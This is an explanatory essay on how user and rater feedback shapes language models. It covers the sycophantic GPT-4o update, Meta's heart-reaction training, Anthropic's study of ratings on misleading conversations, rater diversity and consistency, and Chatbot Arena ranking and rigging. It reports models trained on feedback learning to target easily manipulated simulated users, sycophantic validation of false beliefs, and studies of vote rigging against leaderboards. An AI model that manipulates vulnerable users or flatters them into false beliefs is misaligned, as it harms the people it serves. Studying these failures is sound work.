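Software companies usually trust A/B tests more than any other evidence because random assignment makes the two groups of users comparable, but it doesn't correct a biased measure. Suppose 900 of 1,000 rated conversations are routine, and both versions of an assistant get 80 percent approval on them. In the other 100, the user has a false belief. The old version corrects it and gets 60 percent approval, while the new one agrees and gets 85 percent. Overall approval is 78 percent for the old version and 80.5 percent for the new one,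 so the test favors the sycophantic version. Testing more users would make the company more certain of this result without removing the bias.

Adding usage data would not have helped OpenAI much, because usage, like users' preferences, depends on whether people enjoy the conversation. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

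Averages can also hide harm to a small group. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to identify and target those users even when they made up only 2 percent of the total, and behaved appropriately with everyone else. At that rate, a reviewer reading conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would expect only one of those users to be vulnerable. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not that any commercial assistant has learned it.

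### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, let volunteers test some updates early, and block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B test results look good.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI reported that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. Its public statements on the episode do not give the weight of the thumbs reward before or after the rollback, or explain how it measures satisfaction over time. Its 2026 summary of the training data for GPT-6 Astra doesn't describe raters at all. As of late 2026, outsiders have OpenAI's word that it made a change but can't check what the change was.

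Return visits still mattered to OpenAI, which wrote in the August statement that it pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because that shows the product is useful. That month it also released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

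### A cleaner test at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta isolated the effect that OpenAI could not. Meta's assistant lets users press on a reply to add a heart, called a Love reaction. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then used it to train three versions of a Llama model, varying only the weight given to this prediction and keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety the same. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

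| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Average helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on expert raters' comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the drop of 0.25 means a typical reply from the first version would beat one from the third about 56 percent of the time. Users gave more hearts to replies that the experts' reward model scored lower.

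People often add a heart as they leave a conversation, so the models trained on hearts learned to say goodbye (the "bye" column). The most heavily trained version sometimes did so turn after turn, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first version. Their tone also became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

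Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so it did little to reward the assistant for correcting users. They concluded that the model was probably useful only for tone and style. They did not measure sycophancy, however, and a cheerful reply can be accurate.

### Ratings of conversations that could mislead

In January 2026, Anthropic researchers and academic colleagues looked at the same problem from the other direction, by asking which conversations users had already rated well. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched for conversations with Claude that could weaken a user's own judgment. They distinguished three ways this could happen:

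- The user may come away with false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms a suspicion that it has no way of checking.
- The user may hand over moral judgments, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- The user may hand over personal decisions, for example by sending a breakup message exactly as Claude wrote it.

One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 showed a severe risk of false beliefs. This risk most often came from sycophantic validation, which was far more common than outright invention.

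The ratings come from a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8 percent of the ratings were thumbs-up. In all three categories, the share was higher for conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Sharma and colleagues report that the pattern was consistent across subjects, so it does not arise merely because people rate more generously when they talk about certain subjects, such as relationships.

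The pattern changed when users appeared to have acted on what Claude told them. Ratings fell below average when users had acted against their own values or adopted judgments that weren't really theirs. This is partly a result of the method, because expressions of regret were among the signs used to classify these conversations. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they had not discovered the mistake.

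These ratings are limited evidence. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, so a positive one may reflect twenty useful replies rather than the flattering one. Users also saw no alternative replies, and they might have rated a more candid one just as highly. The grading is also rough. Over 95 percent of the grades fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe".

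Timing could also explain part of the gap. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from about 73 percent in December 2024 to about 84 percent in October 2025, and risky conversations became more common over the same period. If all the risky conversations had come from June 2025 onwards, they would show roughly 83 percent approval even if users rated them no higher than other conversations from those months. Comparing conversations within the same month would remove this effect.

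### Does the bias reach the reward model?

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would pass such a preference on to an assistant. They wrote 360 conversations designed to lead an assistant to take over the user's judgment, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each 32 times. They then applied best-of-N selection with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. As N grew, the share of risky replies barely changed.

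This is mildly reassuring, because the raw thumbs ratings gave reason to expect an increase, but it also means that choosing by this reward model did not reduce the problem. However, the test conversations were artificial, and the AI grader was inconsistent and measured something broader than sycophancy. In one published example, a parent asks whether to give in to a toddler who wants more television. Both replies advise holding firm, but the grader marked the more commanding one as risky and accepted the one that added "you know your kid". A parent dealing with a tantrum might reasonably prefer the more commanding reply.

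### Who clicks and who doesn't

At Meta, about one message in a thousand got a heart, so the 28 percent gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies, but everyone who used that version got the new style. Han and colleagues also counted every reply without a heart as a negative example, so a plain, correct answer that the user read and acted on without clicking counted against its style.

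Thumbs ratings exclude users who don't rate, which creates a different bias. Anthropic points out that people are more likely to rate a conversation that was very helpful or very bad. Rating a conversation also sends its full text to the company, without the user's name, and this may deter people who have discussed something private. The mix of raters also changes over time. As models make fewer basic errors, fewer people report them, so emotional conversations can make up a larger share of the ratings without becoming more common in use.

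Flattery can look more popular than candour, even when users like it no more, if they are quicker to give a thumbs-up to flattering replies. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 replies are flattering, and users like 90 percent of both kinds. They give a thumbs-up to 1 percent of the flattering replies they like and 0.2 percent of the other replies they like, and a thumbs-down to 0.5 percent of all the replies they dislike. The flattering replies then get 90 thumbs-up and 5 thumbs-down, or 95 percent approval. The other replies get 162 and 45, or 78 percent.

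Users rate replies to their own messages, which may add to this if the conjecture about author-coupled rating is right. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, repeated the conjecture after the GPT-4o episode, but the episode doesn't test it because OpenAI had no comparison group of independent raters.

### What the ratings are good for

Thumbs ratings have advantages over paid judgments. Users bring their own tasks, and they often know things that no hired rater could, such as whether the code ran on their computer or the letter sounded like them. Han and colleagues argue that paid raters who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of the people using the product. The large number of ratings also makes up for some of the crudeness of a single click. When the researchers trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness data with only one answer kept from each pair, its accuracy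 was just 3 percent lower than with full pairs. Their model for predicting hearts also forecast how the rate of hearts would change across ten earlier versions of the assistant, with a correlation of 0.95.

The thumbs-down is probably more useful than the thumbs-up. OpenAI notes that it usually means something went wrong, and a reader with access to sources can then find out what. If the answer was false, the company has found an error that its own tests missed. If the answer was a correct but unwelcome correction, the click shouldn't count against it. That conversation belongs in the company's sycophancy tests because it is a real example of a user disapproving of a candid answer.

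A thumbs-up is good evidence about matters that are the user's to decide, such as length, format and tone, but poor evidence that a medical claim is true or that a quarrel was the other person's fault. A company could therefore sort conversations before training and exclude ratings from any in which the user has stated something that could be wrong. Han and colleagues suggest a related safeguard, rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply already scores well for helpfulness. They have not tested it, and it would reduce sycophancy only if the helpfulness score itself favoured needed corrections.

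For launch decisions, they recommend using predicted hearts alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety. Even then, a fall in approval should prompt an investigation rather than automatically block the release. In the laboratory, people gave lower ratings to a chatbot that put accuracy first, so a rule against any loss of approval would tend to stop a company from releasing a more candid assistant.

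## Surveys of many raters: disagreement, diversity and unstable answers

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from whoever chooses to click, and the company usually knows little about those people. Researchers can instead recruit raters deliberately, record who they are and compare their judgments. This shows where raters disagree, but not why. Two raters may disagree because one made a mistake, because they hold different values, or because neither had an opinion until they were asked for one. A developer needs to know which reason applies in order to correct mistakes, preserve differences in values and ignore answers made up on the spot.

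### PRISM: linking ratings to people

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) is the main early example of this kind of work. A team led by Hannah Rose Kirk surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries about their backgrounds and what they wanted from AI. The British and American samples matched the census. About 1,400 participants then held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. The project focused on values and controversial issues, where the researchers expected people to disagree. Each rating links to a participant's profile, so anyone can check whether a result depends on who took part.

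According to the Oxford Internet Institute, the ranking of models in PRISM changed depending on whether the researchers counted only Americans or only Europeans. Some models also did relatively worse on controversial topics than on neutral or professional tasks. PRISM can show that two populations prefer different models, but not which population rewarded the more accurate answers.

It also provides little evidence about disagreement over a single answer, because participants wrote their own prompts and only one person rated the replies to each prompt. About 99 percent of its comparisons are in English.

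### Mistakes and sincere differences

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, distinguish errors, such as misread instructions and misclicks, from legitimate variation in human judgment. They report that raters disagreed on more than 30 percent of the examples in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and that error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. A developer who keeps only the majority's choice discards the legitimate differences along with the errors.

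They recommend publishing every rater's judgment. When a single decision is unavoidable, they suggest recording the dissent with it, as courts do. But a misconception fits neither of their categories well. A rater who believes antibiotics cure flu has understood the instructions and clicked the button they meant to, so the choice looks like legitimate variation even though the belief is false.

### People's preferences vary more than models' answers

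Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the answers that raters usually see cover what people want. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as help with public speaking, and chose among four short answers to each. One answer was the default reply of Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers selected the other three to represent the two ends and the middle of a scale of values.

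Most of the requests used one of two scales that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed from worldwide surveys. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

People's choices varied widely on both scales within every country but differed little between countries. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models and had GPT-4o place the answers on the scales. In English, almost all the models gave secular and self-expressive answers on average, which matched the preferences of only 41 percent of participants.

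The 41 percent figure may exaggerate the mismatch. The researchers left out every choice of the default Llama answer, which Americans picked 61 percent of the time and Indians 35 percent. Without those choices, an average American's position on each scale is based on about three answers. With so few answers, someone choosing at random could easily land well away from the middle, so chance alone would make people look more varied than they are. When the researchers included the default answers, preferences shifted towards self-expression, though a substantial share of people in each country still leaned towards survival values.

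### Why drawing more answers doesn't help

Raters can express a preference only among the answers they are shown. Suppose a user writes, "I've been offered a job far from my parents, who are getting frail. Should I take it?" and a model puts family duty first in 4 percent of its answers. If a rater sees four independent answers, the probability that at least one puts family duty first is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15 percent. Otherwise, a rater who would have preferred such an answer has to pick a different one, and the dataset records a preference for that one. If the model never puts family duty first, sampling more answers won't show how many people want it to.

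Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four answers from each of several models. On average across models, 15 percent of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30 percent contained a survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably make the values in the answers more varied. Drawing from several models doesn't solve the problem either if their answers all lean toward the same values.

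Their solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely to appear in the same set. They simply ask one model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values". For the job offer, the four might be:

- Answer A: take the job, because your own growth matters and you can visit.
- Answer B: stay, because caring for your parents comes before a career.
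- Answer C: compare the salary with the cost of care, because the family needs financial security.
- Answer D: ask your parents and siblings what they want, and decide together.

With this method, the share of sets containing a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share containing a survival-oriented answer rose from 30 to 53 percent.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn different values from such sets. They used GPT-4o to simulate a rater who always favoured one value and trained Llama models on its choices. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Each figure shows how often the trained model beat the original at expressing the favoured value, so 50 percent means no change.

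| Favoured value | Answers drawn from one model | PRISM's answers, drawn from 21 models | Four answers written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Across four training methods, two model sizes and four values, answers written together gave the best result in 31 of 32 comparisons. However, no people took part, and the same AI judge chose the training answers and scored the results. The experiment shows that ordinary answer sets can fail to reveal preferences, but not that people would prefer the resulting models.

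The four answers may express different values and still all accept a user's false claim. A developer could use the same method to produce more pairs in which one answer accepts the claim and the other corrects it. Zhang and colleagues did not try this, and answers generated this way may also differ in tone or quality.

### The people behind Community Alignment

Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters, of whom 1,192 lived in India, 703 in Brazil, 672 in the United States, 531 in Italy and 505 in France. The raters earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. About 66 percent of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM.

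The instructions asked raters to give their personal opinions without using outside sources and to ignore what the company might value. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same answers.

Recruiting a representative group was difficult. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. In India, 69 percent of the raters were men. The task instructions were in English, so raters in every country needed to know some English, and most were highly educated. In the United States, 77 percent had at least completed post-secondary education. Zhang and colleagues ran a second round of recruitment and selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance education and warn against calling the subset fully representative. Well-educated raters may be better at spotting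 false claims, which may also help explain the dataset's small agreement gap.

### How familiar answers crowd out the rest

Raters can also narrow a model's answers without favouring any particular set of values. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises 2025 evidence that raters tend to prefer text to which a base model assigns high probability, even among equally correct answers. Researchers call this typicality bias. Collecting more ratings does not remove it, because many raters share it.

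The RLHF formula shows what happens next. Training multiplies an answer's old probability by exp(β × r). If typicality bias adds α × ln(old probability) to the score r, and the answers are otherwise equally good, the result is:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + αβ)

Suppose three equally good answers start at 60, 30 and 10 percent, and αβ is 1. Training squares the probabilities and rescales them to about 78, 20 and 2 percent. The chance that a set of four random answers includes the rarest one falls from 34 to about 8 percent, so most raters in the next round of data collection will not be able to choose it.

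Researchers disagree about which stage of training causes most of the narrowing. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. For 40 to 79 percent of TruthfulQA questions, the aligned model's answers to the same question all had essentially the same meaning. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites another 2026 analysis, which found that much of the loss occurred during supervised fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and dataset. Preference training is probably one cause among several.

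Less variety is fine on factual questions, such as those in TruthfulQA, if the repeated answer is right. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) points out that it is harmful when people have different values, because a narrow model then represents only some of them. Typicality bias might also favour popular myths, since they are familiar too, but comparing equally correct answers cannot test that.

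Some remedies target the answers instead of the raters. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* describes Verbalized Sampling, which asks a model for several plausible answers and the probability of each, and DivPO, which keeps rare, high-quality answers. Replacing people with AI judges may not help, because *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that AI judges also prefer text that is easy for them to predict.

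### Does the rater have a preference at all?

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to preference data and distinguishes four things that a rating may reflect. Each example in the table shows two or more scores out of 100 that one PRISM participant gave to the same answer.

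| Type | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no opinion | A reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact: something went wrong with the task | A reply that merely repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 | Fix the form or screen the raters |
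| Genuine preference: the rater has a real view, though it may not be settled | A reply that agreed with a political statement got 63 and 85 | Train on it and preserve disagreement |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose several tests of whether a preference is stable. In the repeat test, a rater scores the same item again later. They found 44 cases in PRISM where a participant's scores for exactly the same prompt and answer differed by at least 15 points, with an average difference of 35. Based on their own reading of each case, they classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They examined only inconsistent ratings, so these counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are.

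Eight of the 44 cases involved factual questions. One participant rated an accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache, a container hidden for a treasure-hunting game, at 89 points once and 15 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues classify seven of the eight as non-attitudes. But on a factual question, the rater may not have checked the answer, and giving them a source would be more useful than discarding the rating.

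Their broader count is less convincing. They flagged 136 of 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM, or 20 percent, because the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart on very similar prompts. But only 65 of these pairs involved identical answers, so in some of the other 71, people may have sensibly given different scores to different answers.

The rewording test compared people's ratings of the same request worded in different ways. It used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. On three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the same request. The exact rate is uncertain because there were only three pairs, chosen by one researcher.

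In the order test, a rater sees the same two answers twice, with their positions swapped. A rater who picks the left-hand answer both times is responding to position. Ghafouri and colleagues define this test but report no results for it. Like the repeated items that check raters' effort, these tests would miss a rater who reliably rewards flattery or one who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting".

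### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that filtering out the most inconsistent raters in PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The inconsistency was therefore partly systematic, and adding more raters would not fully cancel it out.

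This filter measured how much a rater's scores varied among requests on the same theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of that person's scores. It did not use the repeat or rewording tests. But requests on one theme can differ greatly in harm. A rater who gives 90 to every request about drugs looks more consistent than one who gives 10 to a question about side effects and 95 to a request for help making drugs, though the second rater may have read more carefully. The filter may therefore favour people who judge by topic, which could partly explain why the remaining raters were stricter. The flipped verdicts show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves reward models.

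Screening people in advance would not work well, because demographics, political views and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues instead suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5 percent adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also recommend leaving greetings and other routine exchanges out of preference data, since few people have a real preference about them.

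### Raters under strain

The same person may also judge differently depending on working conditions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Elena Kopteva and Vitaliy Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained stress could change what raters reward, for example by making them prefer answers that validate feelings quickly and intensely. Contractors may move between moderating disturbing material and comparing chatbot answers, and strain from the moderation could affect their comparisons.

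Suppose rested raters choose a measured answer over an effusive one 60 percent of the time, and strained raters do so 45 percent of the time. If half the judgments come from strained raters, the measured answer wins 52.5 percent of the time. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions makes that estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 60. Shared conditions can also make judgments less independent. If every pair of judgments has a correlation of 0.1, 100 judgments carry about as much information as 9 independent ones.

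This differs from sycophancy because the user need not have expressed any belief. The idea is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no completed study. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, with much less from preference rating. A company could test the idea by recording each rater's hours, breaks and previous tasks, which public datasets usually omit.

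### Facts need evidence and values need variety

Majority voting lowers accuracy when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right, as with errors that only an accountant would catch. If a common misconception leaves each rater with a 40 percent chance of being right, a majority of 101 independent raters is right only about 2 percent of the time. Recruiting raters from more countries helps if they make different mistakes, but the same misconception can be common in all of those countries.

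No source can settle a question of value, such as whether someone should put a career before ageing parents. A company that trains a model on one standard for such questions imposes it on users who disagree.

When an answer involves both, the factual check should come first, as with the reply about flu. If a devout user with type 1 diabetes asks whether prayer can replace insulin, some raters will prefer an answer that speaks warmly of faith and others a purely medical one. Both preferences are legitimate, but either answer has to say that stopping insulin can be fatal.

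### Training a model to speak for a group

One way to respect different values is to train a separate model for each group of users. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines what else such training changes. The researchers used survey answers from the Pew Research Center to represent 13 American groups defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. In each training pair, the preferred answer was the one most common in the group. They adapted four small open models to every group using three methods.

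DPO gave the best match. On questions where groups' most common answers differed, the models chose their own group's answer 41 percent of the time, up from 29 percent.

The researchers then tested these models for sycophancy with factual questions and with Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The prompts did not identify the user's group. In all four cases, models aligned with Republicans validated the writers less than the original models did. Models aligned with Democrats validated them more in three of the four cases, but in all four they gave up fewer correct answers when challenged. Training on a group's opinions therefore changed how the models treated users in general.

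The study does not show that the models flattered the group they had learned to represent, because the models had no information about whether the user belonged to it. Zhao and colleagues also point out that a model may have learned a group's views on a topic such as family duty and judged the disputes differently, without becoming more deferential. The models' tendency to go along with a belief stated in the question did not clearly depend on the group. A direct test of group flattery would have users express false beliefs common in the group and compare the aligned model's answers with the original model's.

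The researchers trained each version only once and did not compare against randomly formed groups, so some differences may come from chance or other features of the data. Their results do show that a single overall sycophancy score can mislead, because some measures rose while others fell, and averaging them hid about half of the total movement. Of the 52 models trained with DPO, 9 looked almost unchanged on average even though at least one measure had moved by more than a standard deviation.

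### A rule for sorting prompts

A company can avoid some of these problems by deciding what kind of claim a prompt contains before anyone rates the answers. The rule below extends the practice of labelling claims by validity and giving raters different instructions for objective and subjective questions, but nobody has tested the rule as a whole.

| Kind of claim | How to recognise it | Who should judge | What to reward |
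|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Good evidence or a test can settle it | Someone with sources or expertise, without a vote | A correct answer, including a correction if the user is wrong |
| Contested | Informed people still disagree after seeing the evidence | Several raters with different backgrounds, whose judgments remain separate | A fair account of the main positions, whichever side the user takes |
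| Personal | It concerns the user's own feelings, tastes or goals | The user | Respect for the preference, without accepting false claims or harm to others |

Raters should sort each claim separately rather than give the whole prompt one label, because a prompt can contain all three kinds. Suppose a user writes, "I enjoy food more since I gave up meat. Eating animals is wrong, and humans can't digest meat anyway. Help me plan a family dinner." The enjoyment is personal, the moral claim is contested and the claim about digestion is false. A good answer would plan the meal and briefly correct the mistake about digestion, without arguing about the user's ethics.

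The rule fails when people dispute whether the evidence has settled a question. The sorter can also be sycophantic, for example by calling a false claim "contested" to avoid contradicting the user. Some facts, such as a tenant's rights, depend on place and date, so a correct answer for one user may be wrong for another.

The personal category is the easiest to misuse. It fits feelings, such as "my sister hurt me," and goals that only the user can set, such as "I want to be a novelist." It does not fit "my sister is selfish," which judges someone who is not there to reply, or "my book is ready for publishers," which an editor could dispute. If the user's own rating decides claims like these, the company is again rewarding flattery.

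When sorters disagree about whether a claim is factual or contested, it is safer to look for evidence first. The search takes a few minutes, and the company can still ask a varied group of raters if it settles nothing. Without a search, raters may end up voting on a false claim, and those who believe it could win.

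## Records behind each judgment compared with raw win rates

To treat factual, contested and personal claims differently, a company needs to know which kind each rater was judging. A win rate omits this information, along with everything else about the individual votes.

### What a win rate of 60 percent can hide

Suppose a company compares an agreeable model with a more candid one, and the agreeable model wins 600 of 1,000 votes. In 200 of the comparisons, the user had stated something false. The person who wrote the prompt judged 150 of them, and independent raters who checked sources judged the other 50.

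| Votes counted | Wins for the agreeable model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All votes | 600 of 1,000 | 60% |
| User made no false claim | 480 of 800 | 60% |
| User made a false claim | 120 of 200 | 60% |
| False claim, judged by the prompt's author | 105 of 150 | 70% |
| False claim, judged by an independent rater who checked sources | 15 of 50 | 30% |
| Total if the 30% rate applied to all false claims | 540 of 1,000 | 54% |

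The agreeable model wins 60 percent of the votes whether or not the claim is false, so the difference appears only when the company also looks at who judged the false claims. If the checked rate of 30 percent held for all 200 votes on false claims, the agreeable model would win 60 of them instead of 120, and its total would fall to 480 + 60 = 540. It would still lead, but by 8 percentage points instead of 20. Because the checked rate comes from only 50 votes, it could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 44 percent, which puts the model's adjusted share of all votes between about 52 and 57 percent.

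Authors may have chosen the agreeable answer more often for reasons other than liking to be agreed with. The independent raters also checked sources, and they may have received easier prompts. Suppose that authorship has no effect, and that all raters choose the agreeable answer for 25 percent of obvious mistakes and 75 percent of obscure ones. If the authors judged 15 obvious and 135 obscure mistakes, and the independent raters judged 45 obvious and 5 obscure ones, we would expect the authors to choose the agreeable answer in exactly 105 of 150 cases and the independent raters in exactly 15 of 50.

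Random assignment, as in the proposed test of authorship, rules out this explanation. If the company also randomly chooses which raters must check sources, the four resulting groups face similar prompts, and the company can measure the effects of authorship and checking separately.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

The best-known win rates come from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how voting worked when the research organisation LMSYS ran the site. A visitor wrote a prompt and read answers from two unnamed models that the platform had picked. The visitor could vote for either answer, declare a tie or reject both as bad, and learned the models' names only after voting. The site fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and used them to rank the models.

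When both answers accept a user's mistake, the right vote is "both are bad." Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a dataset of 128,287 Arena votes, gives that vote the same score as an ordinary loss, so the distinction is lost. Almost no prompt recurs with a different pair of models, so nobody can check whether another person would have voted the same way.

The choice of competitors also affects the ranking. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, explain that Bradley–Terry rankings work like a Borda count, an election rule that gives a candidate a point for each rival a voter ranks lower. Suppose three of five voters rank a candid model first, an agreeable one second and a weak one last. The other two rank the agreeable model first, the weak one second and the candid one last. Most voters prefer the candid model to the agreeable one, but the agreeable model ranks first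 because it wins 70 percent of its comparisons on average and the candid one wins 60 percent. The agreeable model's average is higher because every voter prefers it to the weak model. If the site removed the weak model, the candid one would rank first.

### Adjusting for style and tone

LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, published by the site's operators in August 2024, tries to separate the substance of answers from their presentation. It adds four features to the Bradley–Terry formula: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each feature is measured as the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, so 20 extra tokens (words or parts of words) matter far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Fitting the formula gives an estimate of how much each feature helps an answer win, and any remaining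 advantage counts toward the model's score.

Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient eight times that of lists, the next largest. After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emojis and tone to the ranking formula. A language model labeled the tone of each answer, and very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. With these features included, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

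Both analyses are observational, as each acknowledges, and longer answers may win because they contain more information. Explaining why a belief is wrong takes more words than accepting it, so adjusting for length could take credit away from a good correction. Neither analysis adjusts for agreement, so a short, neutral reply that accepts the Great Wall myth would keep any advantage it gained by agreeing.

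### "The Leaderboard Illusion" and Arena's reply

Meta had tuned the experimental Llama model for human preference. Arena complained that Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces. Arena also released more than 2,000 of its head-to-head results for public review.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before Llama 4 was released. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. If the scores of identical models vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model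 scored 1,059 and 1,097.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Chatbot Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. Raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

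In a point-by-point reply, Arena argued that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of voters, and that any company may test several variants. It also objected that a simulation of the gains from private testing assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena estimated that the gain would be about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes and would shrink towards zero as new votes arrive.

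These are fair points about the size of the effect. The paper gives inconsistent figures for its simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. But Willison noted that Arena's first response on social media did not address the most interesting problem, that companies could keep the scores of rejected variants secret.

Collecting new votes corrects for luck but not for a preference that voters share. If one of 27 variants wins because it flatters people more, new votes from the same public will confirm its lead. Choosing a variant by its Arena score is a form of best-of-N selection, with voters in place of a reward model. Arena maintains that any substantial gain must come from a better model, which is true only if "better" means whatever voters prefer.

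### Rigged votes and fragile rankings

Some voters may also be dishonest. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested vote rigging on about 1.7 million past votes and found that hundreds of rigged votes could raise a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that roughly a thousand votes could change the ranking if the site has no bot protection. Its researchers worked with Arena's developers on defences that make such attacks substantially more expensive.

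Using a public set of about 100,000 votes, Fleisig and colleagues found that dishonest votes, slanted prompts and adding other models could together lift a model by up to 45 places. All three studies simulated attacks on stored data, so they show that the ranking is vulnerable but not that anyone has rigged it.

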